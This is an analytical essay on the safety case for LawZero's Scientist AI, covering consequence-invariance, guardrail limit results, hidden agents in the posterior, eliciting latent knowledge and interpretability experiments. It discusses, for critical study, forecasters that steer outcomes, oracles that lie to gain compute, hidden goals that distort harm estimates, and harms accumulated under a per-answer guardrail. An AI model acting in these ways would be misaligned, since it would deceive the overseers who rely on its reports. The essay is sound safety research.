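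Passing the test does not show that a Predictor matches the posterior, because one that answers 0.5 to everything passes too. The proof also holds for any prior, including a bad one. If the designers' prior gave ball 17 a probability of 0.5 for no good reason, swapping it with ball 62 would not preserve prior probabilities, so the test would no longer include that swap. The posterior could then keep favoring ball 17 and still pass. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the definition provides neutrality only as far as the prior is even.

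### Steering a random walk

Bengio and colleagues use an example of self-fulfilling forecasts to show what the test can rule out. A marker starts at zero on a number line and moves one unit left or right at a time. The chance that it moves right equals the system's published forecast for its current position, but this chance cannot go below 1/4 or above 3/4. Every forecast in that range is accurate, so a forecaster could steer the marker while always forecasting accurately.

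For instance, a Predictor could pull the marker towards +5 by forecasting a step to the right with probability 0.75 at positions left of +5, 0.25 at positions right of it, and 0.5 at +5 itself. In the long run, the marker would spend 78% of its time within one step of +5.

The test excludes this strategy. One shuffle swaps left and right, so the forecast for a step right at position 3 must equal that for a step left at position −3. The steering Predictor gives 0.75 for the first and 0.25 for the second. In general, a consequence-invariant Predictor that pulls the marker towards +5 from one side must pull equally hard towards −5 from the other.

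Bengio and colleagues state two limits. First, the test does not protect against a Predictor that steers toward a target the shuffle leaves in place. For example, a Predictor that forecasts 0.75 to the left of zero and 0.25 to the right will pass this mirror test while holding the marker near zero as firmly as the other Predictor held it near +5.

The second limit is that the protection depends on how many counterparts an outcome has. If shuffles carry an outcome to nine others, and no two of the ten can occur together, a Predictor that treats all ten alike can give each at most a tenth of the probability. An outcome without counterparts gets no protection. In a variant of the example, the marker moves around a circle from a random starting point. Every position then has a counterpart at every other position, so no consequence-invariant Predictor can steer the marker to a particular place.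 The counterparts must also be expressible as questions in the Predictor's list. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyze it.

Real disasters may lack such symmetries. If the prior puts the loss of human control over AI at 0.01 and continued control at 0.99, no shuffle can swap the two. The test then limits steering towards a loss of control only if that outcome has other counterparts, and the random walk doesn't help to find them. Even the mirror test relies on choosing a prior that treats all possible published forecasts as equally likely.

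### Safety in the limit

The most direct route from accuracy to safety is a limit result in an appendix to the 2026 paper. The designers choose a harmful event and measure how much the guarded system raises its log-odds, compared with a system that never answers. (The log-odds of an event are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen.) If harm has a probability of 0.001 when the system stays silent and 0.002 when it answers, the increase is about 0.69. Write a(Q) for this increase when the system uses Predictor Q, and A for the largest increase the designers will tolerate. As training continues and the Predictor Q_t approaches the posterior P_n,

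a(Q_t) → a(P_n) ≤ A.

Bengio and colleagues identify two assumptions. The first is accuracy, meaning that Q_t approaches P_n. The second is that the posterior is safe under its own guardrail, which is the inequality on the right.

The uniqueness of the optimum doesn't establish accuracy, because training can settle in a local minimum and never get near the optimum. The paper instead assumes that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior's on all but a vanishing share of the questions that arise in use.

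Even if the Predictor's estimates converge to the posterior's, the guardrail's decisions may not converge, because it either releases an answer or withholds it. Suppose it withholds any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by 0.02 or more, and the posterior's estimate for some answer is exactly 0.02. If the Predictor's estimates approach 0.02 from below, a guardrail using them would always release the answer, while one using the posterior would withhold it. Exact ties should be rare, and a safety margin would deal with them.

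A safe posterior is harder to establish because the guardrail checks one answer at a time, and harm may come from many answers together. With a threshold of 0.02, the guardrail allows an answer that raises the log-odds of harm by 0.01. If 500 such increases add up, the log-odds rise by 5, which takes the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.13. Bengio and colleagues say that developers must check or assume the condition for each deployment and work out how the effects of separate answers combine.

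Real networks also never reach this limit. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that computing exactly the desired probability is "not achievable with finite compute". In 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the Predictor "will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution". The posterior is a consistent distribution, so by their own account the trained network will not be at the global optimum. Rounding alone can prevent an exact match. For example, the posterior after two heads in four flips is 9/25, which a finite string of binary digits can only approximate. This error is harmless, and the 2026 paper gives a separate bound for Predictors with larger errors.

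### From outputs to internals

Defining aims by their effects is one way to extend the argument to the network's internals. Bengio and colleagues suggest in the 2026 paper that intention can be recognized in behavior because it reliably produces an outcome that behavior without an aim would almost never produce. A network that always outputs the posterior shows no such sign of intention beyond what the posterior itself would produce. On this definition, an internal process that ranks outcomes but never changes an answer does not count as an aim.

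But under this definition, the conclusion holds only if the network's answers match the posterior exactly. Suppose a network has an internal ranking of outcomes that affects its answers to one question in a million. By this definition, it has an aim if those answers reliably bring about a highly ranked outcome, and it has none if the remaining errors disappear. We can use the output argument to show that a ranking doesn't affect the answers at the optimum, but not to determine whether the ranking exists.

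Another argument is that nothing in training would create aims. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that a persistent goal requires many coordinated choices, which a randomly initialized network is very unlikely to make. They describe the target of training as equally free of goals, so the difficulty is preventing goals from arising along the way. Training should therefore give no feedback based on the consequences of answers. Bengio adds that this must cover anticipated consequences as well as actual ones. Otherwise, training could favor a network that models how biased predictions now would reduce its errors later, for example by persuading engineers to give it more computing power.

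These rules remove one obvious source of aims, but a goal-directed process could still arise because it helps to fit the data. Fornasiere and colleagues allow that the estimator may end up with "unstated implicit preferences", and they expect the other component's explicit reasoning to make such preferences easier to find.

The designers directly restrict the Predictor's internals in one way, by giving it no memory between questions, so two identical queries get the same answer. This makes a long plan harder to carry out, but Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that a hidden agent might reconstruct its situation from the wording of a question. They suggested omitting references to the AI system from queries where possible.

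### Bengio's restatement in 2026

In a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that the new objective is "globally minimised by the Bayesian predictor". He compared the Predictor to a climate model, whose output stays the same even if people do something stupid with it. He explained consequence-invariance as a rule that developers may train the causal model only to fit past data, and may not choose predictions for their future effects.

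Bengio contrasted this with older proposals for an "oracle", an AI system that only answers questions. If developers used reinforcement learning to reward an oracle for accurate predictions over the long term, it could earn reward by lying now to get more computing power later, or by making the world easier to predict. Scientist AI is supposed to avoid this because its loss is computed on fixed past data. He said of self-fulfilling predictions that once the question specifies which prediction the system publishes, "now there's only one answer".

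The guarantee he described was probabilistic and did not require the network to reach the optimum. He said that neural networks will always make mistakes, but that the chance of a trained system achieving a difficult and harmful goal of its own would be exponentially small. He also said the mathematics requires training from scratch, so a developer who fine-tuned an existing language model would lose the guarantee. His claim about the network's internals was weaker than "no room", because he said the network could still contain hidden beliefs that it does not express in natural language. LawZero likewise presents the safety case as a formal argument that rests on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee.

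### Agents inside the hypotheses

The posterior is an average over theories, some of which contain strategic agents, so it may not be the neutral target that the argument has assumed so far. In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised the concern that the posterior might give weight to hypotheses that explain the data and also encode hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues discussed this concern in 2025 and credited it to him.

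For example, in one possible theory, an intelligent agent generates all the training records and plans to give false answers about harm later. Until then, the agent matches the ordinary theory of the world on every record, so both theories fit the data equally well. If the agent theory has most of the posterior probability, a network at the training optimum will repeat the agent's answers. A unique optimum does not prevent this, because the answer that matches the posterior is the manipulated one.

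Bengio and colleagues first replied that hidden goals make a theory longer, which lowers its prior probability. Ten bits of "agentic instructions" cut it by a factor of 1,024, and elaborate plans would need many more bits. This reply is strong if the agent theory is the ordinary theory plus a few extra instructions. If both theories fit the data equally well, ten extra bits leave the agent theory with about 0.1% of the posterior. If the ordinary theory gives an action a 5% chance of causing harm and the agent theory gives it none, the posterior average is still 4.995%. The agent theory would need more than 80% of the weight to bring that average below 1%.

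The reply is weaker if the agent is not a separate addition to the theory. The laws of physics include no description of human beings, yet human beings evolved under them. Similarly, a short theory could describe simple rules from which agents eventually emerge, and the prior would penalize the length of the rules without a separate penalty for the agents' goals. The theory would still need to specify how those agents produce the records in our dataset, which may take many bits. Whether it would be longer or shorter than the ordinary theory is an open question, and the penalty for ten added bits doesn't settle it.

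The penalty also applies to each theory separately. There are 1,024 ways to fill ten extra bits, and if 100 of them produced a suitable agent, their combined prior would be about a tenth of the ordinary theory's. For complex behavior, probably a far smaller fraction would produce a suitable agent, so adding up these priors matters less than the possibility of agents that emerge from short rules.

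A theory's weight can also change with the question. If the situation described in a question is 5,000 times as probable under the agent theory as under the ordinary one, odds of 1 to 1,024 become almost 5 to 1. The agent theory then has 83% of the weight, and the estimated harm in the example falls from about 5% to 0.85%. An agent theory with negligible weight on average could therefore have most of the weight in an unusual situation that it predicts well.

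Their second reply was that adding an agent would make a theory predict worse. One reason is that the theory might fit the data less well, but a theory whose agent copies the ordinary theory's predictions on every past record fits those records equally well. The other reason is that a network with limited computing power would have less capacity left for accurate predictions elsewhere if it worked out a complex plan for taking control. That may well discourage such plans in real networks, but the exact posterior has no computational limit. The reply therefore fails at the optimum that is supposed to guarantee safety, and more computing power would bring the network closer to that optimum. Bengio and colleagues said that this threat needs more research.

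In 2026, Bengio and colleagues added that a posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself. If the evidence points to a malicious agent, an accurate posterior should predict the harm that agent would do. Suppose a theory with such an agent has 30% of the posterior weight and gives a proposed action a 50% chance of causing harm, while a harmless theory has the other 70% and gives it a 0.1% chance. The weighted average is about 15%, which should lead the guardrail to block the action. If a theory with such an agent dominates the posterior, it should also show up when people ask the system to explain the data.

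This works when the agent is part of the world that the theory describes and the theory predicts its actions correctly. If the theory identifies someone as a spy, for example, the estimated risk rises. But in the earlier example, the agent determines what the theory predicts, including about harm. If that theory has 90% of the weight and gives no chance of harm, while the ordinary theory gives a 5% chance, the average is 0.5%. The agent's theory lowers the estimate, and applying Bayes' rule doesn't reveal an error.

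Bengio and colleagues assume that, under a broad prior, theories able to support a difficult harmful plan make up only a small part of the space. If so, the 90% in this example is unrealistic. They do not prove this assumption, and the limit result offers no independent check on it, because its safety condition relies on the posterior's own estimate of harm, which an agent theory could have distorted.

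## What correct outputs reveal about internal computation

Even if the posterior is harmless and a network matches it on every question, the argument that there is "no room for hidden aims" still requires an inference from the network's answers to the computation behind them. With four coin flips, we can write down and compare several computations that give the right answers.

### Three networks for four flips

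Network A applies Bayes' rule. For each coin, it multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed flips, then divides the result for "biased" by the sum of the two. Network B counts the heads and looks up the answer in a table with five entries. Network C works out the share of flips that landed heads and looks that up in its own table. Here is what each does with heads, heads, tails, tails:

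| Network | What it computes from the flips | How it reaches an answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0313 for "fair", 0.0176 for "biased" | Divides 0.0176 by the sum | 0.36 |
| B | 2 heads | Looks up 2 | 0.36 |
| C | A share of 0.50 | Looks up 0.50 | 0.36 |

The networks also agree on the other fifteen sequences, so all three have an expected loss of 0.570, the lowest possible. Further training on this loss would not turn one into another, because the gradient is zero at the minimum. Developers often add a second penalty, for example on large weights, which could favor one of the three, but the scoring loss itself favors none of them.

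Only network A compares the two hypotheses. B and C contain no separate numbers for "fair" and "biased", and training could fill in their tables from simulated outcomes without computing any likelihoods.

### What correct answers force

A network that gives correct answers must have different internal states for inputs with different posteriors. Suppose two heads and three heads produced identical activations in some layer, and later layers received no other information. The network would then give the same answer in both cases, and at least one answer would be wrong. The coin example has five posteriors, so the network needs at least five states. A layer of two on-off units has only four, so a network that passed all its information through such a layer could not reach a loss of 0.570.

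Inputs with the same posterior may or may not share an internal state. Network B counts heads, so all six sequences with two heads share a state after the count, while a network that stored an answer for each sequence could represent them differently until the last step.

Anyone with full access to the activations could therefore work out the number of heads. Researchers often look for such information with a *probe*, a simple model trained to read a quantity from a network's activations. A suitable probe would find the number of heads in all three networks, and could also find the share of heads and the posterior odds, because on four flips each of these quantities determines the other two. So a successful probe doesn't show which quantity the network uses. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the answers.

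### What correct answers leave open

A network can process evidence in different orders and reach the same answer. A variant of network A could start with equal odds and update them after each flip, multiplying the odds of "biased" by 1.5 for heads and by 0.5 for tails. For heads, heads, tails, tails, the odds would be 1.5, 2.25, 1.13 and finally 0.56. If the network read the same flips backwards, they would be 0.5, 0.25, 0.38 and 0.56. The final odds are the same, even though after two flips they clearly favor "biased" in the first order and clearly disfavor it in the second.

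With two coins, this makes no difference. But a network searching a vast space of theories might use its running odds to select which ones to develop further, and the reading order would then affect which theories it examined.

The quantity a network uses to rank the hypotheses can vary too. A network could rank the coins by how close their chance of heads is to the observed share of heads. With two heads or fewer in four flips, the share is closer to the fair coin's 0.50, and with three or four it is closer to the biased coin's 0.75. The posterior favors the same coin in all five cases, so a network could rank by closeness and then look up its probability in a table. Its outputs on four flips would not reveal the substitution, although outputs on longer sequences could.

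A network could even multiply the weight of "biased" by ten in one layer and divide it by ten in a later one. Its answers would still be exact, although the layers in between would give that hypothesis ten times its correct weight.

### When exact agreement fixes the last layer

Lookup tables are easy to invent, so one might ask whether real networks with the same outputs have more in common. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that, under certain conditions, they do. Their result covers networks that choose among labels with the formula

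p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)).

Here f(x) is the *embedding*, a list of M numbers that the network computes from the input just before its output. Each label y has its own list of M numbers, g(y), called the *unembedding*. The network multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products to get a score for the label, and the formula turns the scores into probabilities. Many image classifiers and language models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, have this form.

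The proof compares two labels, a and b. The sum in the denominator cancels, which leaves

log [p(a | x) / p(b | x)] = f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)).

If two networks give the same probabilities, the left-hand side is the same for both, so the right-hand sides must match. Each pair of labels gives one linear equation that connects the two embeddings. With M independent equations, we can solve for one embedding in terms of the other: f(x) = A f′(x), with the same invertible matrix A for every input. The labels must be varied enough to supply M independent equations, which takes at least M + 1 labels. Language models usually have more than enough. GPT-2, for example, chooses among about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), many more than the number of dimensions in its embedding.

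This constrains the networks' internals. If a linear probe can read a concept from one network's embeddings, a linear probe can read it from the other's too. Roeder and colleagues also found that the embeddings of separately trained networks came closer to this relationship with more data, larger networks and longer training.

The theorem covers only the last step before the answer. The function f can contain any number of layers, and two networks can compute the same f in different ways. Roeder and colleagues point out that swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function. That difference is trivial, but networks can also differ substantially, since one could compute f by applying Bayes' rule and another by looking up a count.

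The theorem is also of little use for yes-or-no questions, the kind Scientist AI's Predictor answers. Two labels give only one equation, so equal outputs determine only one number in the last layer, up to a constant factor. That number is the log-odds of the answer, which anyone could calculate from the output. For zero to four heads, it is −2.77, −1.67, −0.58, 0.52 and 1.62 in networks A, B and C. If the last layer contains a thousand numbers, the theorem does not constrain the rest.

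### Nearly equal outputs, different embeddings

No trained network matches its target exactly, so it matters whether the result still holds when there are small errors. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that it may not always hold. Their Theorem 3.1 states that, for networks of the same form with at least three labels, the KL divergence between two networks' output distributions can be arbitrarily small while their embeddings remain far from linearly related.

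In an example with four labels, each label has a vector of length ρ that points in one of the four compass directions. In one network, "cat" is east, "dog" north, "truck" west and "ship" south. The other network swaps "dog" and "truck". Each picture's embedding is a vector of length 1 that points in the direction of the correct label. In both networks, then, for a cat picture, "cat" scores ρ, the two neighboring labels score 0, and the opposite label scores −ρ.

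At ρ = 3, both networks give "cat" a probability of 0.91, but one gives "dog" 0.045 and "truck" 0.002, while the other swaps these two numbers, so the KL divergence is 0.129. At ρ = 12, both give "cat" a probability of almost 1 and the divergence falls to 0.00007, although the embeddings have not moved. The embeddings of cat and truck pictures still point in opposite directions in one network and at right angles in the other. A linear map sends opposite vectors to opposite vectors, so no linear map can turn one set of embeddings into the other.

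Nielsen and colleagues simulated pairs of this kind. As the label vectors grew from length 3 to length 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001. Their measure of similarity, the mean canonical correlation, never rose above 0.001; it is 1 when two sets of embeddings are linear transformations of each other.

Their Corollary 3.2 applies the idea to training. If every input in a dataset has a single correct label, two networks can both get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible log loss and still have dissimilar embeddings. In the compass example at ρ = 12, each network's loss is about 0.00001.

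These results show that such pairs exist, but not that training produces them. To look for real cases, Nielsen and colleagues repeatedly trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. They limited each embedding to two numbers, so each picture became a point on a plane. Pictures of the same category formed clusters, but the clusters' positions varied between runs. Trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one run, and between automobiles and horses in another. The two networks had almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55.

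The swapped clusters resemble the ones in the proof, but the experiment is weaker evidence about near-optimal networks than it may seem. The two networks' outputs differed a great deal, with a KL divergence of about 1.13 in one direction and 1.12 in the other. Neither network's loss was close to zero, and guessing all ten categories with equal probability would give a loss of 2.30. The experiment shows that networks with equal losses can differ in both their functions and their embeddings, but it doesn't provide an example of two networks that almost agree on every picture and still differ internally.

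### A stricter measure of agreement

KL divergence weights each disagreement by the probability of the label. In the compass example at ρ = 12, one network gives "dog" a probability of about 6 in a million for a cat picture, and the other gives it about 4 in 100 billion. The first is more than 100,000 times the second, but the difference adds very little to the divergence because both probabilities are so small.

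Nielsen and colleagues therefore defined a distance that compares rescaled log-probabilities, so that unlikely labels count too. They proved that if this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the embeddings is at most 2Mε, where 0 means equivalent and values near 1 mean unrelated. For the CIFAR-10 pair, M is 2 and the distance is about 1.55, so the bound is 6.2, which is too large to be informative.

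Results were more encouraging for networks that sorted points on a plane into categories. As the hidden layers widened from 16 units to 256, separately trained networks became closer under the new distance, and their embeddings became more alike. Large networks may therefore be more similar internally than the theorems require. That extra similarity would come from how training behaves, since the loss itself permits dissimilar solutions.

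Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, worked out when a small KL divergence is enough. They measured the distance D between two networks' label scores, or *logits*, and proved that a small D guarantees similar embeddings. If neither network ever gives a label a probability below τ, where τ is less than 1/3, then

D² ≤ [4 (log τ)² / τ] × KL.

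In the coin example, no answer has a probability below 1/17, and the factor in brackets is about 546. A KL divergence of 0.0001 then keeps D² below 0.06. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens must give some token a probability of 1/50,000 or less, which makes the factor at least 23 million. With the same divergence, the upper bound on D² is then at least about 2,300. Nielsen and colleagues show that the dependence on τ is nearly the best possible, so a different proof would not improve the bound much.

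They also tested the difference in *distillation*, where a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. Students that matched the teacher's logits kept more of its internal structure than students that minimized KL divergence. On one image dataset, linear probes could recover the teacher's concepts from the logit-matching student but did very poorly on the KL-trained student. Scientist AI cannot simply use logit matching, because it requires a teacher whose logits are available, and nobody can compute the posterior that would have to be the teacher.

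### Eliciting latent knowledge

In AI safety, the gap between a system's outputs and its internal computation is best known from the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show after a sequence of actions. Some actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the footage looks fine. The predictor may need to represent the tampering internally to predict this footage correctly, even though it outputs only a video.

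The designers add a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on easy cases, where people can tell what happened. Christiano and colleagues compare two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal representation of the vault into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. In the easy cases, people are right, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. In a case of tampering that people cannot detect, the direct translator reports that the diamond is missing, while the human simulator reports that it is still in the room.

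Like the coin networks, the two reporters compute different things and get the same score. Better labels can rule out some reporters that imitate a human observer, but not all of them. For instance, a person could secretly tamper with the camera and then label the result correctly, which would penalize a reporter that imitates a naive observer. But a reporter could imitate an observer who checks for every trick a person might think of. It would match all these labels and still miss tampering that relies on physics no human understands.

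Christiano and colleagues argue that having AI assistants teach people more physics may not be enough, because gradient descent may acquire some knowledge with much less computation than it takes to explain that knowledge to people. People who instead adopted the best predictive model outright might find nothing in it that corresponds to "diamond". These worst cases show how a training method could fail, but not how often it would.

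### LawZero's reply

Scientist AI has an advantage over the basic vault design because its data would record a label only as a claim, so a mistaken label wouldn't teach the Predictor that the diamond is there. In the basic design, if the people who label the vault videos make a mistake, the human simulator copies it and gets a lower loss than the direct translator. Bengio and colleagues also require the Explainer to include the truth of each recorded claim among its latent statements, so the Predictor has to give a probability that the claim is true.

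Their main reply to ELK is that these latent statements do work in the prediction. Suppose the question is whether the diamond is gone, and the Explainer proposes the statement "Someone tampered with the camera". The Predictor gives it a probability of 0.4. It puts the chance that the diamond is gone at 0.9 if there was tampering and at 0.05 if there wasn't. The system then averages:

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.39.

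The Predictor could output 0.05 by this route only if at least one of the three numbers were wrong. Too low a probability of tampering would make odd features of the footage harder to explain. A high probability of tampering with little effect on the answer would conflict with other records about theft. Bengio and colleagues argue that the training loss would penalize either error, so a false conclusion cannot come from steps that are all accurate. During training, gradients from the latent statements also flow back into the Predictor, which favors explanations that help predict the data over ones that merely sound good.

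### Explanations as further outputs

The probabilities in an explanation are answers to questions. LawZero's Requirement 3.34 already covers every question in the Predictor's list, so at the training optimum these answers equal the posterior whether or not anyone presents them as an explanation. Scoring them can help training get closer to the optimum, but it adds no further constraint at the optimum.

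With a larger table, Network B can also output explanations of its predictions. For a fifth flip after two heads in four, its explanation is that the coin is biased with probability 0.36, that a biased coin lands heads with probability 0.75, and that a fair one does so with probability 0.50. The predicted probability of heads is therefore 0.36 × 0.75 + 0.64 × 0.50 = 0.59. Both the prediction and the explanation are correct, but the network did not do the reasoning about hypotheses that the explanation describes. It only counted heads and looked up numbers.

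The averaging is a stronger constraint. When the system answers this way, its software combines the stated probabilities. That step is known because engineers built it that way, and this would be true under any loss. The guarantee is limited because the network still computes each probability in its hidden layers and the Explainer still chooses which statements to consider. The design also allows the Predictor to answer directly, without an explanation.

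Requiring more correct outputs can also make some mechanisms impractical. A network could store a table of answers for sixteen sequences of flips, but not for every statement in a natural language, so it has to reuse parts of its computation. Bengio and colleagues use a similar point to argue that latent statements will keep their ordinary meaning. A statement about the diamond has to fit measurements, paraphrases, translations and many people's reports. A single shared representation is the most compact way to fit them all, and a hidden meaning would take extra bits to encode. This is the best argument for the Explainer, because it applies to how a network of limited size could work. But it depends on claims about capacity and about what training tends to find, and Bengio and colleagues list it among the premises that need testing.

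One reason for doubt is that the wrong meaning may not need many extra bits. "The diamond is in the room" could come to mean "A careful observer would conclude that the diamond is in the room". Scientist AI needs a model of what people believe anyway to explain what they write, so this second meaning would use machinery that the theory already contains. Direct measurements that contradict common beliefs would count against it, and LawZero's data would include some. But they can't expose the substitution in cases nobody has measured, which by definition include undetectable tampering.

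Bengio has said that he cannot completely rule out a drift in meaning, and suggested checking the latent statements against an ordinary language model's use of the same words. This would catch crude errors but help less with the vault, because an ordinary language model learns from what people write and may share their blind spots. Bengio and colleagues also propose testing whether answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation, but the human simulator could pass those tests as easily as the direct translator.

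Bengio and colleagues concede that eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) "is not fully resolved", because internal representations could contain beliefs that no statement in the system's language expresses. Such beliefs may never reach the Explainer. They also acknowledge that hidden layers may contain deductions missing from the answers. Bengio considers this tolerable for a guardrail, which can block an action when the system reports uncertainty about whether it is harmful. With enough data and computing power, the system's confident answers should be reliable.

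That defense depends on the answers being accurate, as they are at the exact optimum. But a real network makes errors, and a belief that never appears in words could affect which questions the network gets wrong.

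## Experiments on what near-optimal predictors compute inside

The theorems about equal outputs describe which internal differences a loss permits, but not which ones training produces. To study the latter, several groups have trained small networks on artificial data whose exact posterior or underlying law they already knew. Some of these networks contain a recognizable copy of the posterior, while others predict almost perfectly using computations that look quite unlike Bayes' rule or the underlying law.

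### Belief states in transformers

The best evidence that training leads to Bayesian internals comes from experiments with *hidden Markov models*, sources of symbols whose current state an observer cannot see. One of them, Mess3, has three states, each with its own letter (A, B or C). In one version, the source stays in its current state with probability 0.70 at each step and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It then emits the resulting state's letter with probability 0.60 and each of the other two letters with probability 0.20.

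To predict the next letter as well as possible, an observer needs the posterior over the three states, called the *belief state*. An observer who starts with equal probabilities has the belief state (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) after seeing one A and (0.73, 0.13, 0.13) after two. Each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible sequences form a fractal.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer to predict the next letter using log loss, without giving it the hidden states. After training, they recorded 64 numbers from its last layer for each sequence and fitted a linear map from these numbers to the exact belief state. The map reproduced the fractal and also worked on held-out sequences. The match improved during training as the loss fell. When they randomly shuffled the belief states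 across sequences, the fitted points collapsed to the center of the triangle.

Mess3's next-letter probabilities already determine the belief state, which makes this result less surprising. In the version above, the probability that the next letter is A is 0.26 plus 0.22 times the probability that the process is in A's state. A network with correct outputs must therefore keep this information until almost its last step.

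In a second, harder test, Shai and colleagues used a source that emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer who doesn't know where each group of three begins can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which give the same probability for the next bit. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's internal representations of these states. These distances closely followed those between the exact belief states (R² = 0.95) and only loosely followed differences in next-bit probabilities (R² = 0.31), so the network had kept distinctions it didn't need for predicting the next bit. Shai and colleagues explain that two belief states can give the same probability for the next bit but different probabilities for a later one, so a network that merged them would eventually predict worse.

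Even so, the training optimum doesn't require a linear representation of the belief states. The paper cites a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the second task perfectly without one, so gradient descent happened to find the linear representation. The paper also says that its experiments did not test whether the network uses this representation to update its beliefs.

### A different quantity in the middle of the network

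Bayes' rule updates the belief state one letter at a time, starting each update from the previous result. A transformer instead uses *attention* to combine information from all earlier positions at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines how a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 computes its predictions without these sequential updates.

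They found that attention treats each letter as if it were the only evidence, works out how far it would move the belief state from its starting point, and adds up these corrections:

M = π + Σ [P(current state | letter at position s) − π].

Here π gives each state its long-run probability of 1/3, and the sum runs over all positions s so far. An older letter gives less information about the current state, so in the version of Mess3 above, its correction is multiplied by 0.55 for each step back. The attention weights that Piotrowski and colleagues measured decayed at almost exactly this rate. The next part of the network, which processes each position separately, then transforms M into something very close to the exact belief state.

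M and the posterior can rank the hidden states differently. After the sequence A, A, A, A, B, the formula and Bayes' rule give these values:

| Hidden state | Sum of separate corrections (M) | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|
| A's state | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| B's state | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| C's state | 0.05 | 0.14 |

A's state ranks first in M, while the posterior slightly favors B's. Piotrowski and colleagues did not look for such reversals, and their formula fits the activations closely but not perfectly. Still, the trained network gives nearly optimal answers while computing an intermediate quantity that is not the posterior. The reversal is harmless here because the network keeps all three states until the later step corrects their weights. It could matter in a network that used a sum like M to decide which theories to develop further.

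The architecture determines the form of M. If the source moves to each of the other states with probability 0.45, the factor of 0.55 becomes −0.35, so a letter's influence changes sign with every step back. A single attention head cannot produce this pattern because attention weights cannot be negative. In such cases, Piotrowski and colleagues found that networks with one head predicted worse, while networks with two heads used one for the positive contributions and the other for the negative ones. All the networks were trained on the same log loss, but how they could reach a low value depended on their architecture.

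### Bayesian wind tunnels

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, test whether transformers perform Bayesian inference or only memorize patterns that resemble it. They use tasks they call "Bayesian wind tunnels", each with an exactly computable posterior and far too many possible cases to memorize.

In the first task, a secret code gives each of 20 symbols a replacement from the same set, and no two symbols share one. The network receives some examples and predicts the replacement for a new symbol. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, and every sequence uses a fresh one. If 17 replacements are known, the exact posterior gives each of the remaining three a probability of 1/3. A transformer with 2.67 million weights matched the posterior's entropy to within 0.003 bits on average. Its KL divergence from the posterior on new symbols was about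 0.0008.

The second task used five-state hidden Markov models. Each sequence came from a new model, and the network received a description of that model at the start. Over the 20 predictions it was trained to make, its average error was 0.000075 bits.

Agarwal and colleagues interpret the first network's computation as a three-stage process. The first layer maps the symbols to nearly perpendicular directions, the middle layers focus attention on the remaining possibilities, and the late layers refine the probabilities. Removing any layer raised the error more than tenfold, and one attention head in the first layer was especially important. In the late layers, activations lay along a smooth curve ordered by the entropy of the exact posterior.

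For a new symbol in this task, the entropy depends only on how many replacements have already appeared, so a network that merely counted them would produce the same ordering. That curve therefore doesn't establish that the network keeps a running measure of its own uncertainty. The entropy also doesn't identify the candidates, since two sequences can each leave three possible replacements, with none in common, and have the same entropy. The network can give the exact answer every time by marking the replacements already used and dividing the probability equally among the rest, without representing any complete code, let alone ranking 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them.

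The comparison of architectures also suggests that several mechanisms can solve the first task. An LSTM and a Mamba model, which read a sequence in order and keep a running memory, had average errors of 0.009 and 0.010 bits, close to the transformer's 0.007 in the same comparison. Neither has the attention mechanism that the three-stage account describes.

The second task offers some evidence of convergence. Mamba's final activations formed five clusters, one for each hidden state, much as belief states gather near the corners of the probability simplex. However, a linear readout from those activations explained only 40% of the variation in the posterior's entropy, even though the outputs were accurate to 0.024 bits.

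A variant of the transformer trained without attention in its top two layers had an error of 0.0016 bits on sequences of the training length, about 20 times the full network's error but still tiny. On sequences two and a half times as long, its error was 1.79 bits, compared with 0.029 for the full network. The two networks both had almost optimal training losses, but they had learned computations different enough that their predictions differed substantially on longer sequences.

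### What a probe can establish

Much of this evidence comes from probes. Controls such as reassigning the belief states help rule out the possibility that the probe, rather than the network, did all the computation. But the network may use some other quantity that carries the same information. In four coin flips, for example, the number of heads determines the posterior odds, so a probe might recover the odds from a network that only counts heads.

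Experimenters can separate such quantities by choosing inputs for which one stays the same and another changes. Suppose a network receives sequences of four and six flips. Two heads in four and three heads in six have the same share of heads, but the odds of "biased" are 9/16 in the first case and 27/64 in the second, so the correct answers are 0.36 and 0.30. A network that used only the share of heads would have to give both sequences the same answer. Correct answers would therefore rule out such a network, but not one that used a table indexed by the number of heads and the number of flips.

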